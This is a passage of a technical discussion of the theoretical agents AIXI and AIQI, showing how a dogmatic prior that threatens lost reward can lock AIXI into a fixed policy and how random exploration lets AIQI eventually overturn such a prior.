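While AIXI follows π, both parts predict the same percepts, so no observation changes their relative weights. For ε = 0.01, the threatening environment keeps about 99 per cent of the weight, so any deviation is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

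Suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI does worse than an agent that guesses at random. The programming language that produces the dogmatic prior doesn't have to be very strange, since it can run any program from the original language with only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01.

Random exploration solves this problem. A dogmatic return-predictor in AIQI would predict zero return for every forbidden action. When AIQI takes such an action by chance and gets a positive return, Bayes' rule removes that predictor. AIQI's theorem holds for any prior that gives the correct return-predictor a positive weight, so a bad prior can delay AIQI but not mislead it forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to AIXI.

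But if the threat is real and the forbidden action does end all reward, AIXI with the dogmatic prior never takes it, while AIQI eventually takes it by chance. A world with a real threat looks exactly like one with an empty threat until the agent takes that action, so no agent can be sure of choosing correctly in both.
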